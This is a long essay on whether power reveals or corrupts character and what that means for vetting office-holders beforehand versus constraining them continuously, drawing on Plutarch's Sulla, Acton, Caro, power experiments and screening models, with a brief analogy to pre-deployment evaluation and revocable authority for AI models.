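# Vetting power-holders in advance or constraining them continuously

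## Two explanations of abused power and the remedies drawn from them

Vetting and continuous constraint are two safeguards against the abuse of power. Vetting is any test or choice that aims to keep untrustworthy people from gaining power, such as a background check for a security clearance or a voter's judgement of a newcomer's honesty. Continuous constraint is any arrangement that limits, watches, penalises or can remove people while they hold power, such as an audit, a term limit or impeachment. Most governments use both. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice, since they can test a system before release and restrict what it may do afterwards.

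People who favour vetting over continuous constraint, or the reverse, often appeal to a theory of why power-holders go bad. If power only reveals character, it seems sensible to choose people of better character. But careful choice seems to achieve little if power corrupts the people chosen, and the checks then have to stay in place. Plutarch, a Greek biographer writing shortly before AD 115, set out both explanations in a few lines about a Roman general and declined to choose between them.

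### The case of Sulla

Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war and made himself dictator of Rome in 81 BC. Plutarch writes in *Life of Sulla, 1–38* that Sulla had been merry from his youth, wept easily out of pity, and at first used his good fortune moderately. Romans expected a leader who was attached to the aristocracy but would also help the common people. After his victory, Sulla gathered six thousand survivors of the losing side in a circus and had his men cut them to pieces while he addressed the senate. When the senators heard the screams, he calmly told them to listen to his speech, saying that some criminals were only being taught a lesson. He then published proscriptions, lists of people whom anyone could kill, with eighty names at first and two more batches of 220 within days. He paid two talents for each killing and made sheltering anyone on the lists punishable by death. Many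 victims were killed because others wanted their houses and gardens.

Plutarch contrasts Sulla with his older rival Marius, who had been harsh from the start and whom power made harsher without changing his nature. He leaves for another treatise the question of whether fortune had changed Sulla's nature or authority had revealed an underlying baseness. In the Greek text printed in Sententiae Antiquae's *Unmasking Characters In Power* (2020), the word for the second possibility is *apokalypsis*, an uncovering.

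The biography contains evidence for both readings. Sulla's tears and early moderation suggest that power changed him. But Plutarch also reports that, well before the dictatorship, Sulla would beat people to death on slight grounds and then submit meekly to serious wrongs, and that he fawned on those he needed and was haughty to those who needed him. Plutarch thinks one might conclude that Sulla was stern and vengeful by nature and relaxed his severity out of calculation. When his soldiers beat a senior officer to death during Rome's war with its Italian allies, Sulla let the crime go unpunished because he wanted the command against Mithridates, the king of Pontus, and needed the army's goodwill to get it. On this reading, he was mild because he still depended on other people, and as dictator he no longer had to be.

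A third explanation comes from Plutarch's *Comparison of Lysander and Sulla, 1–5*, which compares Sulla with a Spartan general who obtained his high offices by consent. Sulla rose in a city where money bought arms and men to use them. He lost one election for praetor (a senior magistracy), won the next partly by bribery, and marched six legions on Rome when his rivals transferred his command to Marius. Plutarch does not blame him for forcing his way up in such times, but he refuses to treat Sulla's becoming the first man in Rome as proof that he was the best. A more scrupulous man might never have risen so far. This is now called self-selection, because certain kinds of people seek power and power-holders are therefore not a random sample of the population. Plutarch adds that a disordered city also promotes such people when they present themselves.

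Sulla's last years don't settle whether power changed his character or revealed it. In 79 BC he resigned the dictatorship, left the consular elections to the people, and walked about the forum where anyone could call him to account. This counts against the idea that holding power had made him want more of it. But the day before he died, when he was out of office, he had his servants strangle a local magistrate over an unpaid public debt. A lasting change in character and a lifelong temper would explain this about equally well. Plutarch, who reports these events, wrote nearly two centuries later and drew partly on Sulla's own memoirs.

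Plutarch treated both a change in character and the revelation of existing character as possible. Modern scholars have often claimed that ancient writers thought character was fixed at birth, which would make his question pointless. Christopher Gill examined that claim in *The Question of Character-Development* (1983). He did, however, read the historian Tacitus as showing that the emperor Tiberius's character stayed the same and only became plainer during his rule.

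### Acton, Caro and a line Lincoln did not write

The most famous sentence on the subject comes from a private letter about how to write history. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who edited the *English Historical Review*, had published two new volumes of his history of the papacy. Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, reviewed them for Creighton's journal and sent a covering letter that called the review "the work of an enemy", a phrase preserved in the appendix to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*. Acton and Creighton argued in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of April 1887 about how severely to judge the dead.

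Creighton had presented the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened, and his preface asked for some consideration towards people in authority. Acton, who had the Inquisition in mind, refused. He replied that historians should not presume that popes and kings did no wrong, and that any presumption should be against the holders of power and grow with their power. He wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

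Popular versions of Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt usually drop the word "tends". They also drop the next sentence, in which Acton says that great men are almost always bad men even when they have only influence, and that authority adds the tendency or the certainty of corruption. He therefore believed both that the people who rise are worse than average to begin with and that office makes them worse. Acton does not recommend any way of choosing or checking rulers in the letter. He wanted historians to condemn the powerful after death because the law had failed to reach them in life.

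Creighton replied four days later, conceding several points but explaining the abuse of power differently. He described the popes and kings as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power", and constrained by the institutions they represented. In this account, power brings out a weakness most people share and need not change anyone's nature, so an examiner looking for unusually bad men would find none.

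Herbert Butterfield, a later historian, raised another difficulty when he remarked that Acton's thesis could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn one (Eliohs, an online library of historiography, reproduces the passage). If the office corrupted the man, some of the blame moves from him to the office, which is the reverse of what Acton wanted.

Robert Caro, the biographer of the American president Lyndon Johnson, began as a believer in Acton's saying and moved away from it. He told Chris McGreal of *The Guardian*, in an interview excerpted in Kelly's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power*, that power does not always corrupt and can even "cleanse", but that "power always reveals", because once a man has enough power to do what he always wanted to do, other people find out what that was. On his way up, Johnson blackmailed a girl out of a school election and stole a congressional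 race, but as president he fought for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Caro writes in *The Passage of Power*, in lines collected on Goodreads' *The Passage of Power Quotes*, that a man trying to persuade others to give him power has to conceal things, and needs to conceal less as he obtains it. Plutarch suspected something similar of Sulla.

Caro's position is less strict than his slogan suggests. He claims that power always reveals people, but he also says it can cleanse them, which means it sometimes changes them too.

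Writers often support the idea that power reveals character with a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln: nearly all men can stand adversity, but to test a man's character, give him power. Lincoln seems never to have said it. Snopes' *Did Lincoln Say, 'If You Want to Test a Man's Character, Give Him Power'?* (2019) traces the words to the orator Robert Ingersoll, who used a version of them about Lincoln in a speech in Washington on 16 January 1883 and reworked them for an 1895 lecture. The earliest attribution to Lincoln that Snopes found dates from the early 1930s. Damron (2019), in *Did Lincoln Say, 'To Test A Man's Character, Give Him Power'?*, adds that Horatio Alger's biography of Lincoln, also from 1883, quotes nearly the same lines from an unnamed speaker.

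Ingersoll was praising a man who had passed the test, having held almost absolute power and abused it only on the side of mercy. But the maxim is odd advice for a supporter of vetting, because taken literally it means giving someone power first and judging their character afterwards.

### Disposition and opportunity

These views are easier to compare once two things that shape conduct come apart. A disposition is what someone would do across a range of situations, including situations that have not yet come up. Opportunity covers what the person is able to do and what it would cost: the means to hand, the chance of detection, the need to keep other people's goodwill. Write conduct at time *t* as

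$$C_t = f(D_t, O_t)$$

where *D* is disposition and *O* is opportunity. On the revelation view, *D* stays where it was before office and only *O* changes. The dictator does what the ambitious officer would have done if he could have got away with it. On the corruption view, *D* itself gets worse with time in power, so that the same opportunity leads to worse conduct in the tenth year than in the first. Self-selection concerns the starting value of *D* among those who seek power, and it is compatible with either view. Acton combined it with corruption. Someone else could just as consistently combine it with revelation.

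The two views contradict each other only when they are applied to the same trait in the same person. Power might reveal cruelty that one man already had and make another man cruel. It might also reveal a man's greed while slowly making him less patient with criticism.

Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the same person early and late in their time in power, with opportunity held fixed. This is rarely possible with historical cases, because officials who stay in power usually gain opportunity as they learn the office, appoint friends and outlast rivals. An official who grew bolder for this reason, with no change in character, would look just like one corrupted by power. Psychologists can assign power at random, which at least removes self-selection from the comparison.

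Biographical evidence tends to favour the view that power reveals character, but for a bad reason. In the Star Tribune article *Power doesn't corrupt. It exposes leaders as they really are* (2019), the organisational psychologist Adam Grant argues that the presidency revealed who Richard Nixon had always been, citing a judge's threat in the late 1930s to disbar him over his ethics. Grant's earlier article in Government Executive, *Yes, Power Corrupts, But Power Also Reveals*, discusses the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, who once called himself a good pencil in the hand of his master, Louis Sullivan, and decades later claimed credit for a house that experts attribute to Sullivan. Grant presents corruption as the natural explanation, then counters it with the fact that Wright dismissed his own son for deducting a reasonable salary from a commission.

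A biographer who knows that an official abused power and searches the official's earlier life for a bad deed will nearly always find one. Few people search the early lives of honest officials as hard. An early offence also shows only that some of the disposition to abuse power existed before the official took office, not how much holding office added to it.

### What each remedy consists of

Vetting ends with a decision to accept or reject the candidate. Continuous constraint takes several forms, and they can fail separately.

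- Limits on options put some actions out of the power-holder's reach, as when a treasurer cannot sign a large payment alone.
- Monitoring lets other people find out what the power-holder did. Audits and a free press do this.
- Sanctions are penalties or rewards attached to conduct in office, such as losing an election.
- Time limits end the power on a fixed date, however well the holder has behaved.
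- Removal takes the power away before that date.

Sulla's dictatorship shows how little one of these can do without the others. A law gave him immunity for his past acts and power over life, death and property from then on. When Lucretius Ofella, one of his own commanders, stood for the consulship against his wishes, Sulla sent a centurion to kill him in the forum and told the crowd that he had given the order. Romans knew who was responsible without an audit, but nobody could penalise or remove him.

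Some institutions both vet power-holders in advance and constrain them in office. An election vets newcomers and holds incumbents accountable. Staged empowerment grants power in small steps, each dependent on conduct at the step before, so time in office becomes a series of tests.

The American founders wanted both vetting and constraint. In *The Federalist 57* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written, Madison answered the charge that the new House of Representatives would fill up with men who had little sympathy for ordinary people. He wrote that every constitution should aim first to obtain wise and virtuous rulers, and then to take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous". Election served the first aim, since voters would presumably favour people with some merit. He also counted on the representatives' gratitude, their pride, and their having to live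 under their own laws. But he thought their initial good sentiments would not be enough without frequent elections.

Madison argues that representatives take office with a fresh sense of what they owe the voters, but that exercising power will eventually erase it, so they must have the next election in view before that happens. This adds a claim about speed to the corruption view, namely that a term is short enough if it ends before the holder has changed much. Yet the same election would also restrain a representative whose character never changed, provided he wanted to keep his seat. Madison's remedy works on either diagnosis, which is a first reason to doubt that the remedy depends on the diagnosis.

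An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by hand. Its weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to a given input. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Pre-deployment evaluation, the counterpart of vetting, tests a model's abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it or puts it to work. Revocable authority, a form of constraint, is permission to act that whoever granted it can narrow or withdraw at any time.

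A model's "disposition" here means only the pattern of its responses across inputs, with no assumption about an inner life. Because developers can freeze a model's weights, and nothing comparable is possible with a human official, the revelation view might seem to fit AI almost by definition. The fit is less obvious for an agent that works for weeks, because the material it works from keeps changing even if its weights do not.

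Grant explicitly argues from "power reveals" to vetting, saying that to predict how people will use power, we should find out their motives and values before they have it. If dispositions don't change, one good enough test should be sufficient. "Power corrupts" supports the opposite conclusion, because a candidate who deserves to pass today may not deserve to in five years, so no entrance test can replace checks that last as long as the power does. Vetting has to work despite the camouflage Caro describes, at the time when candidates have most reason to use it. Continuous checks have to hold even after the person under them has changed and may be trying to remove them.

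## What experiments show about people given power

Vetting depends on the assumption that something measurable before people have power predicts how they will use it. Psychologists can test this by measuring people's honesty, giving them power at random, and counting how often they abuse it. Few studies do all three, so the evidence comes from several designs with different weaknesses.

### Changes that look like corruption

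A leader's conduct can get worse, or seem to, without any change in character. The political scientist Brian Klaas describes four ways this happens in his book *Corruptible* (2021). Leaders face choices in which every option hurts someone, so even decent ones end up responsible for harm. People who already cut corners get better at it with practice. Power brings more chances to misbehave. And more people watch a leader, so they discover more of what the leader does wrong. Klaas still thinks that power corrupts, but anyone who ignores these four effects will overestimate how much. For example, a mayor who took bribes in her fifth year but not her first may have taken none at first because nobody offered her any.

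Experiments remove some of these effects. A short game leaves little time to learn new tactics, and the experimenter sees every choice. Random appointment also removes self-selection, which much of the fieldwork cannot rule out, according to Sturm and Antonakis's *Interpersonal Power* (2015). Opportunity is harder to remove, because giving someone power over others mostly means giving them more options.

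### More followers and more options

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to split money with followers in the same room, who had no say. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. An antisocial option gave the leader 50 more points and cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a very antisocial option, which gave the leader 150 more points than the default and cost the followers 180 in total.

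Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues ran the same game with 445 students at a medium-sized European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders (*Does power corrupt the mind?*, 2019). The table shows the share of leaders who chose an antisocial or very antisocial option. The Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the others are raw shares.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
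|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The extra option made antisocial choices more common in both studies. Extra followers did so only in the Swiss one.

Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts, which is true under their definition of corruption as a matter of conduct. But the results could have occurred without any change in the leaders' character. The very antisocial option pays three times as much as the antisocial one, so a leader who wouldn't hurt others for 50 points might always have been willing to do it for 150. The antisocial option also did less harm to each person when there were three followers, because the experimenters kept the total loss at 60 points, so each follower lost only 20. A leader with a fixed rule against making any one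 person lose more than 30 points would refuse that option with one follower and take it with three. The researchers acknowledge that leaders may have felt they were doing less harm to each person.

### Did honesty protect anyone?

Of the two Swiss experiments, only the second can be used to test vetting, because the first didn't measure the leaders' honesty. Several weeks before the second game, Bendahan and colleagues gave the students a personality questionnaire with an honesty scale. On the day of the game, they measured selfishness with a separate game and asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed the antisocial option, and the researchers told all the participants this result.

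Next, 168 students acted as leaders in three stages of five decisions each. All of them began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 leaders chosen at random received two more followers, and in the third they also received the very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. Among leaders whose power grew, the estimated chance of choosing antisocially in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage to 25% in the second and 39% in the third. Most of the increase came with the new option, and the rise between the first two stages fell just short of statistical significance.

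Many leaders broke the standard they had just stated. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power.

Honesty predicted how leaders behaved at the start. A leader one standard deviation more honest than average started about a third of a standard deviation lower on antisocial choices (a standardised effect of −0.33, slightly larger in size than the 0.26 for selfishness). These leaders had full control over another person's pay even in the first stage, so a test taken weeks earlier did predict conduct in power.

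But honesty did not slow the later rise in corruption, although Bendahan and colleagues had expected power to corrupt dishonest leaders more. They write that honesty did not shield leaders from power's corruptive effect, but vetting for honesty could still help. If honest leaders start out less corrupt and everyone's corruption rises by about the same amount, an honest leader with a lot of power should still behave better than a dishonest one with as much, though perhaps worse than a dishonest one with very little. How long this advantage lasts is less certain, because the game was short and 72 high-power leaders are too few to rule out a moderate interaction between honesty and power in either direction.

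The 96 leaders whose power stayed the same decided another student's pay for fifteen rounds, and the chance of five antisocial choices stayed between 13% and 15%. So holding power did not by itself make them behave worse, at least within one session. The other group's behaviour changed with the amount of power they had.

### A test score that power can change

Moral reasoning is an obvious thing to test in a candidate, and many psychologists have treated it as a stable ability that develops with age. Giurge and colleagues measured it after telling leaders how many followers and options they would have, but before asking them to divide the money. The leaders considered three unrelated dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. They ranked some considerations as important, and their score was the percentage of these that appealed to general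 principles of justice and collective welfare.

Leaders with three followers scored lower than leaders with one. In the main model the difference was 6.6 points, about half a standard deviation, among the roughly three-quarters of leaders who received course credit as well as money. All the leaders answered the same dilemmas and could gain nothing from their answers, so extra opportunity doesn't explain the result. This makes the scores better evidence of a change in the person than the payout choices. The result also suggests that a candidate's score may change once they take office.

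This may not affect conduct much. The leaders with three followers reasoned in a less principled way but then paid out about as fairly as the others. The researchers found some evidence that reasoning affected the payouts, but it disappeared in several alternative analyses, and they call it only suggestive.

### Feeling powerful

Another kind of experiment makes people feel powerful without changing what they can do. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues asked whether the effect depends on moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring or generous matters to a person's sense of self. They surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* reports the numbers.

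In the experiment, 102 undergraduates shared a pool of 500 points with other people. Each could take up to ten points. Taking more improved their odds of winning a $100 lottery, but if people took too many, the pool would empty and nobody could win. Beforehand, some wrote about a time they felt powerful and others about an ordinary day. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, people with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and people with a strong one took 5.5.

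The moral-identity score predicted a difference, of two points, only when people felt powerful. This is encouraging for vetting, though it means that watching how candidates behave in ordinary life could miss what a questionnaire picks up. The survey of 173 working adults showed a similar pattern. More assertive people were more likely to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong. But assertive people aren't a random sample, and people who pride themselves on being fair may be less willing to admit cheating.

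Smithsonian Magazine concludes that power doesn't corrupt and only heightens tendencies people already have. This roughly matches the revelation view, but not fully, because remembering power changed how people in the experiment behaved even though everyone had the same options. Some behaved worse and others better.

Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012), in *Does power magnify the expression of dispositions?*, found that powerful people's surroundings can override their dispositions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality* describes their three experiments, in which people played roles such as manager or employee. In one, participants listed charities they liked and came back a week later to choose where to donate. When they had to name charities on a blank screen, powerful participants were more likely than others to name their old favourites.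 When the researchers showed them a list of charities, powerful participants chose others, while the list made no difference to people without power. In another experiment, selfish power-holders hoarded tokens and cooperative ones shared them, until the researchers primed them to act differently.

Guinote and colleagues propose that power makes people rely more on whatever comes to mind easily, which may be a long-standing habit or something they saw a minute ago. If that is right, testing people before they gain power predicts their conduct only where nothing in the job pushes them the other way. Appointing an honest recruit to a corrupt department would then be risky, while a selfish recruit in a well-run department may do little harm.

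These priming studies are weaker evidence than the payout games. Giurge and colleagues, following Sturm and Antonakis, point out that asking people to recall power or play a manager gives them clues about what the researcher expects, and they may act accordingly. Remembering power is also different from having it, and the stakes are often low or imaginary. It is unclear how well the priming results would hold up in larger repeat studies. A second run of the payout game reproduced the effect of extra options on behaviour but not the effect of extra followers.

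### Corruptibility as a trait

The usual argument against vetting is that power will change whoever gets through. But it may not change everyone equally. Let *D* stand for a person's willingness to harm others for gain, and suppose it depends on the amount of power *p* they hold:

$$D(p) = D_0 + kp$$

Here *D*₀ is the person's willingness before they have power, and *k* is how much each unit of power adds to it. The revelation view holds that *k* is zero for everyone, while the corruption view holds that it is positive on average, so it could be much higher for some people than for others. If *k* is a stable trait that a test can detect in advance, vetting can work even if power corrupts.

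It would have to be a different test, though. Suppose Anna has *D*₀ = 2 and *k* = 3, while Ben has *D*₀ = 4 and *k* = 0.5. Anna is the better person today and would do better on an honesty test. With one unit of power, she reaches 5 and he reaches 4.5, and the gap widens as their power grows.

Testosterone is one candidate correlate of *k* in the Swiss study. Bendahan and colleagues measured it in saliva before the game and again on the day of the game, and the two readings correlated at 0.85, so people's relative levels were stable. Power increased antisocial choices more than twice as fast in leaders with high testosterone (a coefficient of 1.91 against 0.81). Mead and colleagues (2018) also treat testosterone as something that may predispose people to corruption by power. Honesty seems to measure *D*₀ and testosterone to correlate with *k*. But the game also changed people's opportunities,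 so *k* here may partly measure how strongly someone responds to temptation.

Testosterone isn't a usable screening test. The men in the sample had more than five times the women's average level, so a cut-off would mostly exclude men. Leaders with low testosterone also became more corrupt. Bendahan and colleagues warn that some traits may both help people become leaders and make them more corrupt in power, in which case screening out those traits has a drawback.

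Moral identity is a more practical candidate. In DeCelles's experiment, people who scored high on it had a negative *k*. Scientific American's *An Important but Rarely Discussed Lesson of the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes a similar finding by Serena Chen and colleagues. When given power, people who treat relationships as tit for tat became more self-serving, while people who attend to others' needs became more generous.

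None of this establishes that corruptibility is a stable trait. To show that, researchers would have to give the same people power on separate occasions, in different roles, and see whether the same ones got worse each time. Staged empowerment would produce this kind of evidence as a by-product, because the change in someone's conduct from one step to the next is a rough estimate of *k*, whereas a single trial period mostly measures the starting level.

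### Who volunteers

Experiments that appoint people at random show how people in general behave with power, but those who apply for it may be different. The Stanford Prison Experiment was long a standard example of situations corrupting ordinary people, but its volunteers may also have differed from people in general. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo's team advertised for male students to join a study of prison life, picked 24 of the 75 who responded, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. The team stopped the planned two-week study after six days because guards were abusing prisoners. Zimbardo wrote that young men chosen for their normality had become "hostile and sadistic" (quoted in Le Texier, 2019).

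The experiment was also a failed attempt at vetting. The researchers interviewed the applicants and chose the most stable, most mature and least antisocial, but their personality measures did not predict how the guards behaved. Carnahan and McFarland suspected that the advertisement had already skewed the pool of applicants. They tested this in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment* (2007), and an earlier manuscript, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, gives the details. They placed nearly the original advertisement in some student newspapers and the same text without the words "of prison life" in others. After screening out applicants with a history of mental illness or antisocial behaviour, they had 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the other study.

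The prison volunteers scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, social dominance and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and lower on empathy and altruism. The differences were small, at most about 0.7 of a point per item on a five-point scale. Using all seven scores, Carnahan and McFarland correctly identified which advertisement 80% of the men had answered, but guessing "not the prison study" for everyone would have been right for 67%. They identified only 16 of the 30 prison volunteers.

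Carnahan and McFarland never ran a mock prison, so nobody knows whether their volunteers would have abused anyone. They noticed that Zimbardo's participants had scored well above the general average on authoritarianism. His team had screened for mental health and past misconduct, but apparently still admitted people who favored hierarchy. Carnahan and McFarland also suggested, in words quoted by The Psychologist, that like-minded people in such a setting may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse". If so, small differences between volunteers could matter more once a group of them works together. Haney and Zimbardo disputed the argument. McFarland and Carnahan replied in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009) that the original study had neglected both self-selection and selection by others.

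Seeking power need not be a bad sign. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, a working paper, let people spend up to $2 of their own $12.30 on the ability to change a partner's earnings, with no way to profit from it. She sorted them by what they did over several rounds:

- 28% were benevolent and never lowered their partner's earnings.
- 37% were capricious and did both.
- 10% were malevolent and never raised them.
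- 24%, whom she calls selfish, bought power once or not at all.

Of those who bought power repeatedly, about 37% only ever helped and 13% only ever harmed. Many bought more power than they used, and many paid as much for control over worthless points as for control over money. They seem to have liked having the choice for its own sake.

Personality, attitudes to risk, authoritarianism and demographics did not help Gidseg tell the types apart, which is discouraging for vetting. But she measured personality with the Big Five traits, which have no separate honesty factor, and honesty predicted conduct in the Swiss study. The selfish type rarely want to hold power, but she suggests they may make the best power-holders, if anyone could identify them.

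### From an hour to years

These games differ from real office in ways that could make power look more or less corrupting than it is. The Swiss leaders could not be caught or punished, which probably made them behave worse than officials who can be. But a session is too short for the slow changes that worry people who think power corrupts, such as getting used to deference or losing touch with people who disagree. The leaders were also students of about 21 who had not sought power and could not lose it. Data on mayors and governors are more realistic, but these officials were not appointed at random.

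The honesty result is also limited because the students' questionnaire scores had no consequences for them, so they had little reason to lie. A candidate for a powerful job knows which answers will get it, and the least honest candidates are the most willing to give those answers even when they are false.

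## The argument for vetting and its hidden premises

Candidates who lie to the examiner are one difficulty for vetting, and there are several others. Anyone who argues that power reveals character, and that choosing the right people is therefore enough, relies on four premises:

1. People's dispositions stay much the same when they gain power.
2. An examiner can detect those dispositions beforehand.
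3. The test is accurate enough, given how many of the candidates are bad.
4. People who fail the test stay out of power.

The revelation view supports only the premise about stability. It counts against the premise about detection, because if character shows only once people have power, nobody can detect it by testing them beforehand.

### What has to stay the same

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make a detailed case for screening leaders by personality. They want to keep out people with very high levels of the "Dark Tetrad" traits, which are Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. Drawing on earlier research, they write that these traits, like most personality traits, seem relatively stable over a lifetime.

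Vetting can still work if people's personalities change somewhat, though. An examiner who picks the best applicant only needs the applicants to keep roughly the same ranking. A pass mark is less reliable, since people who barely passed could fall below it within a few years. We can also learn little about the effects of great power from studies of personality over a lifetime, because few people ever hold such power.

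Vetting therefore doesn't require the revelation view to be true. It only requires test scores to predict conduct in office, as honesty scores predicted conduct in the Swiss payout game, at least at first. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt but still favour screening.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people apply for powerful posts and 10% of them would abuse power. A test catches 80 of these 100 people and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 900. Then 830 people pass, and 20 of them, or 2.4%, would abuse power. But a government that fills 50 offices independently from the people who pass still has about a 70% chance of appointing at least one abuser. The table compares this with having no test, and with a test that catches only half as many abusers.

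| | People who pass | Bad people who pass | Bad share | Chance of at least one in 50 offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 99.5% |
| Test catches 80% | 830 | 20 | 2.4% | 70% |
| Test catches 40% | 870 | 60 | 6.9% | 97% |

Whether 70% is alarming depends on how much harm one office-holder can do alone. Fifty members of a parliament can outvote one bad colleague, but if fifty officers could each launch a missile on their own, one bad officer would be enough to cause a disaster.

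The test also rejects 90 sound people to stop 80 bad ones, so more than half of those who fail deserved to pass. That share grows when bad candidates are rarer. If only 1% of candidates were bad, the same test would stop eight of them and reject 99 sound people.

The 10% is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the job, since a post with more options may tempt more people, as it did in the payout games. If 60% of applicants would abuse a particular post, 480 would pass the test, and 120 of them (25%) would abuse it. A test could therefore work well for junior posts and badly for the top one, even if it were equally accurate for both.

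The example also assumes that nobody changes after passing. Suppose instead that 3% of sound office-holders go bad each year, for whatever reason, and that the bad ones stay bad and stay in office. If the bad share starts at *b*₀, then after *t* years it is

$$b_t = 1 - (1 - b_0)(0.97)^t$$

The bad share rises from 2.4% back to 10% in under three years. The test still helps, since the share after three years would be about 18% without it, rather than 11%. But to keep the share below 5%, a government would have to start retesting or removing people within the first year. The 3% is an illustration, and the experiments on power are too short to give a real figure.

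### Concealment and the size of the prize

The more power a post carries, the more a dishonest candidate gains by fooling the examiner. *Political Selection and the Concentration of Political Power* (Grunewald, Hansen and Pönitzsch, 2015), a University of Bonn discussion paper, examines the consequences in a model of an election.

Two candidates each propose either a risky reform or the status quo, and must carry out what they propose. A candidate's ability *a* is the chance that their reform would succeed. A reform lowers the voter's payoff by *c* and raises it by 1 if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile only if *a* is greater than *c*. Public-spirited candidates care only about the voter's payoff and propose a reform only when their ability is high enough. Egoistic candidates care about the voter's payoff too, but they also value power for its own sake, at *θ* per unit. The voter sees the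 proposals but not the candidates' ability or motives. After the election, the winner gets a share *ρ* of the power and the loser gets the rest. This share ranges from one half, where winning brings no extra power, to 1, where the winner gets all of it.

Able candidates propose reforms, so the voter prefers candidates who propose them. This gives egoistic candidates who aren't quite able enough a reason to propose one as well. The least able imitator, with ability *α*, gains exactly as much from the extra power as he loses by imposing a bad policy:

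$$\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\theta = \left[\tfrac{1}{2} + K\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right](c - \alpha)$$

Here *K* is the share of candidates who propose the status quo. If winner and loser share power equally, the left side is zero and nobody imitates. As the winner's share rises, *α* falls, so less able egoists start to imitate.

One of the paper's illustrations sets *c* and *θ* at 0.6, spreads ability evenly between 0 and 1, and makes 80% of candidates egoistic. The formula then implies that when the winner gets three-quarters of the power, egoists with ability between 0.35 and 0.6 imitate, and a third of all reform proposals come from imitators. That share rises to about 44% when the winner gets 90% of the power. The chance that the winner is public-spirited falls from 20% under equal sharing to 16% in the first case and 14% in the second. Since 20% of the candidates are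 public-spirited, a lottery would choose one more often than the election does in either case.

Grunewald and colleagues show that the chance of a public-spirited winner falls in this way whenever the voter still expects reforms to be worthwhile on average. The winner's expected ability can rise for a while, because the imitators are often more able than the average candidate. Grunewald and colleagues conclude that limiting the winner's power is best only when the conflict of interest is large, meaning that there are many egoists or they want power very much, because spreading power out gives more of it to the candidate the voter turned down. Consistent with this, data from 18 established democracies show that concentrated power went with faster economic growth where voters thought politicians public-spirited, and with slower growth where they thought them selfish. Grunewald and colleagues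 acknowledge that 18 countries are too few to settle the matter.

A vetting test's catch rate depends on the post, and it probably falls as the post gets more powerful, which is when mistakes do the most harm. The model may even understate the problem, because its candidates have to carry out the bad reform to keep up their pretence, whereas a candidate who lies in an interview doesn't commit to anything.

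Limits on power can also help voters learn what kind of politician they have elected. Grunewald and colleagues discuss a model by Besley and Smart in which campaign promises aren't binding and voters judge politicians by what they do in office. A selfish incumbent can behave well to win re-election, or take as much as possible now and lose. Limits on spending and taxes reduce what he can take without revealing that he is selfish, so he gains less by pretending, and more selfish incumbents expose themselves. These incumbents do more damage before they leave office, and the limits help overall only if most politicians are public-spirited.

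### Measures that are hard to fake

Althaus and Baumann recognize that malevolent people can hide their traits. Clinicians usually diagnose psychopathy or narcissism only in people who have committed a crime or run into severe personal trouble. Malevolent people with good impulse control have no reason to see a therapist and rarely get convicted, so researchers have mostly studied the ones who got caught. Questionnaires and interviews don't help much, because a clever candidate can lie. Althaus and Baumann therefore want what they call manipulation-proof measures.

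Althaus and Baumann suggest interviewing a candidate's former colleagues and friends, though a manipulative candidate may have charmed or bribed them. They also suggest background checks by private investigators, and measures of brain activity that might show pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches others in pain. The brain measures would need much more research. One problem is that scientists would have to develop them on known psychopaths, who are mostly unsuccessful ones. Althaus and Baumann say they haven't looked into these methods in detail.

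Harris (2024), in *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence to tackle x- and s-risks* (existential risks and risks of astronomical suffering), argues that even noisy screening is probably better than none. A psychologist who wrote a doctoral thesis on the problem replied in a comment on the post that harder-to-fake measures are also much noisier, so easily faked ones tend to predict individual behaviour better despite their biases.

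The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose an unfakeable brain scan catches 50% of bad candidates and wrongly rejects 25% of sound ones. Of the 725 people who pass, 50 are bad, or 6.9%. The share was the same for the questionnaire once liars had learned to beat it, but the scan turns away 225 sound people instead of 90.

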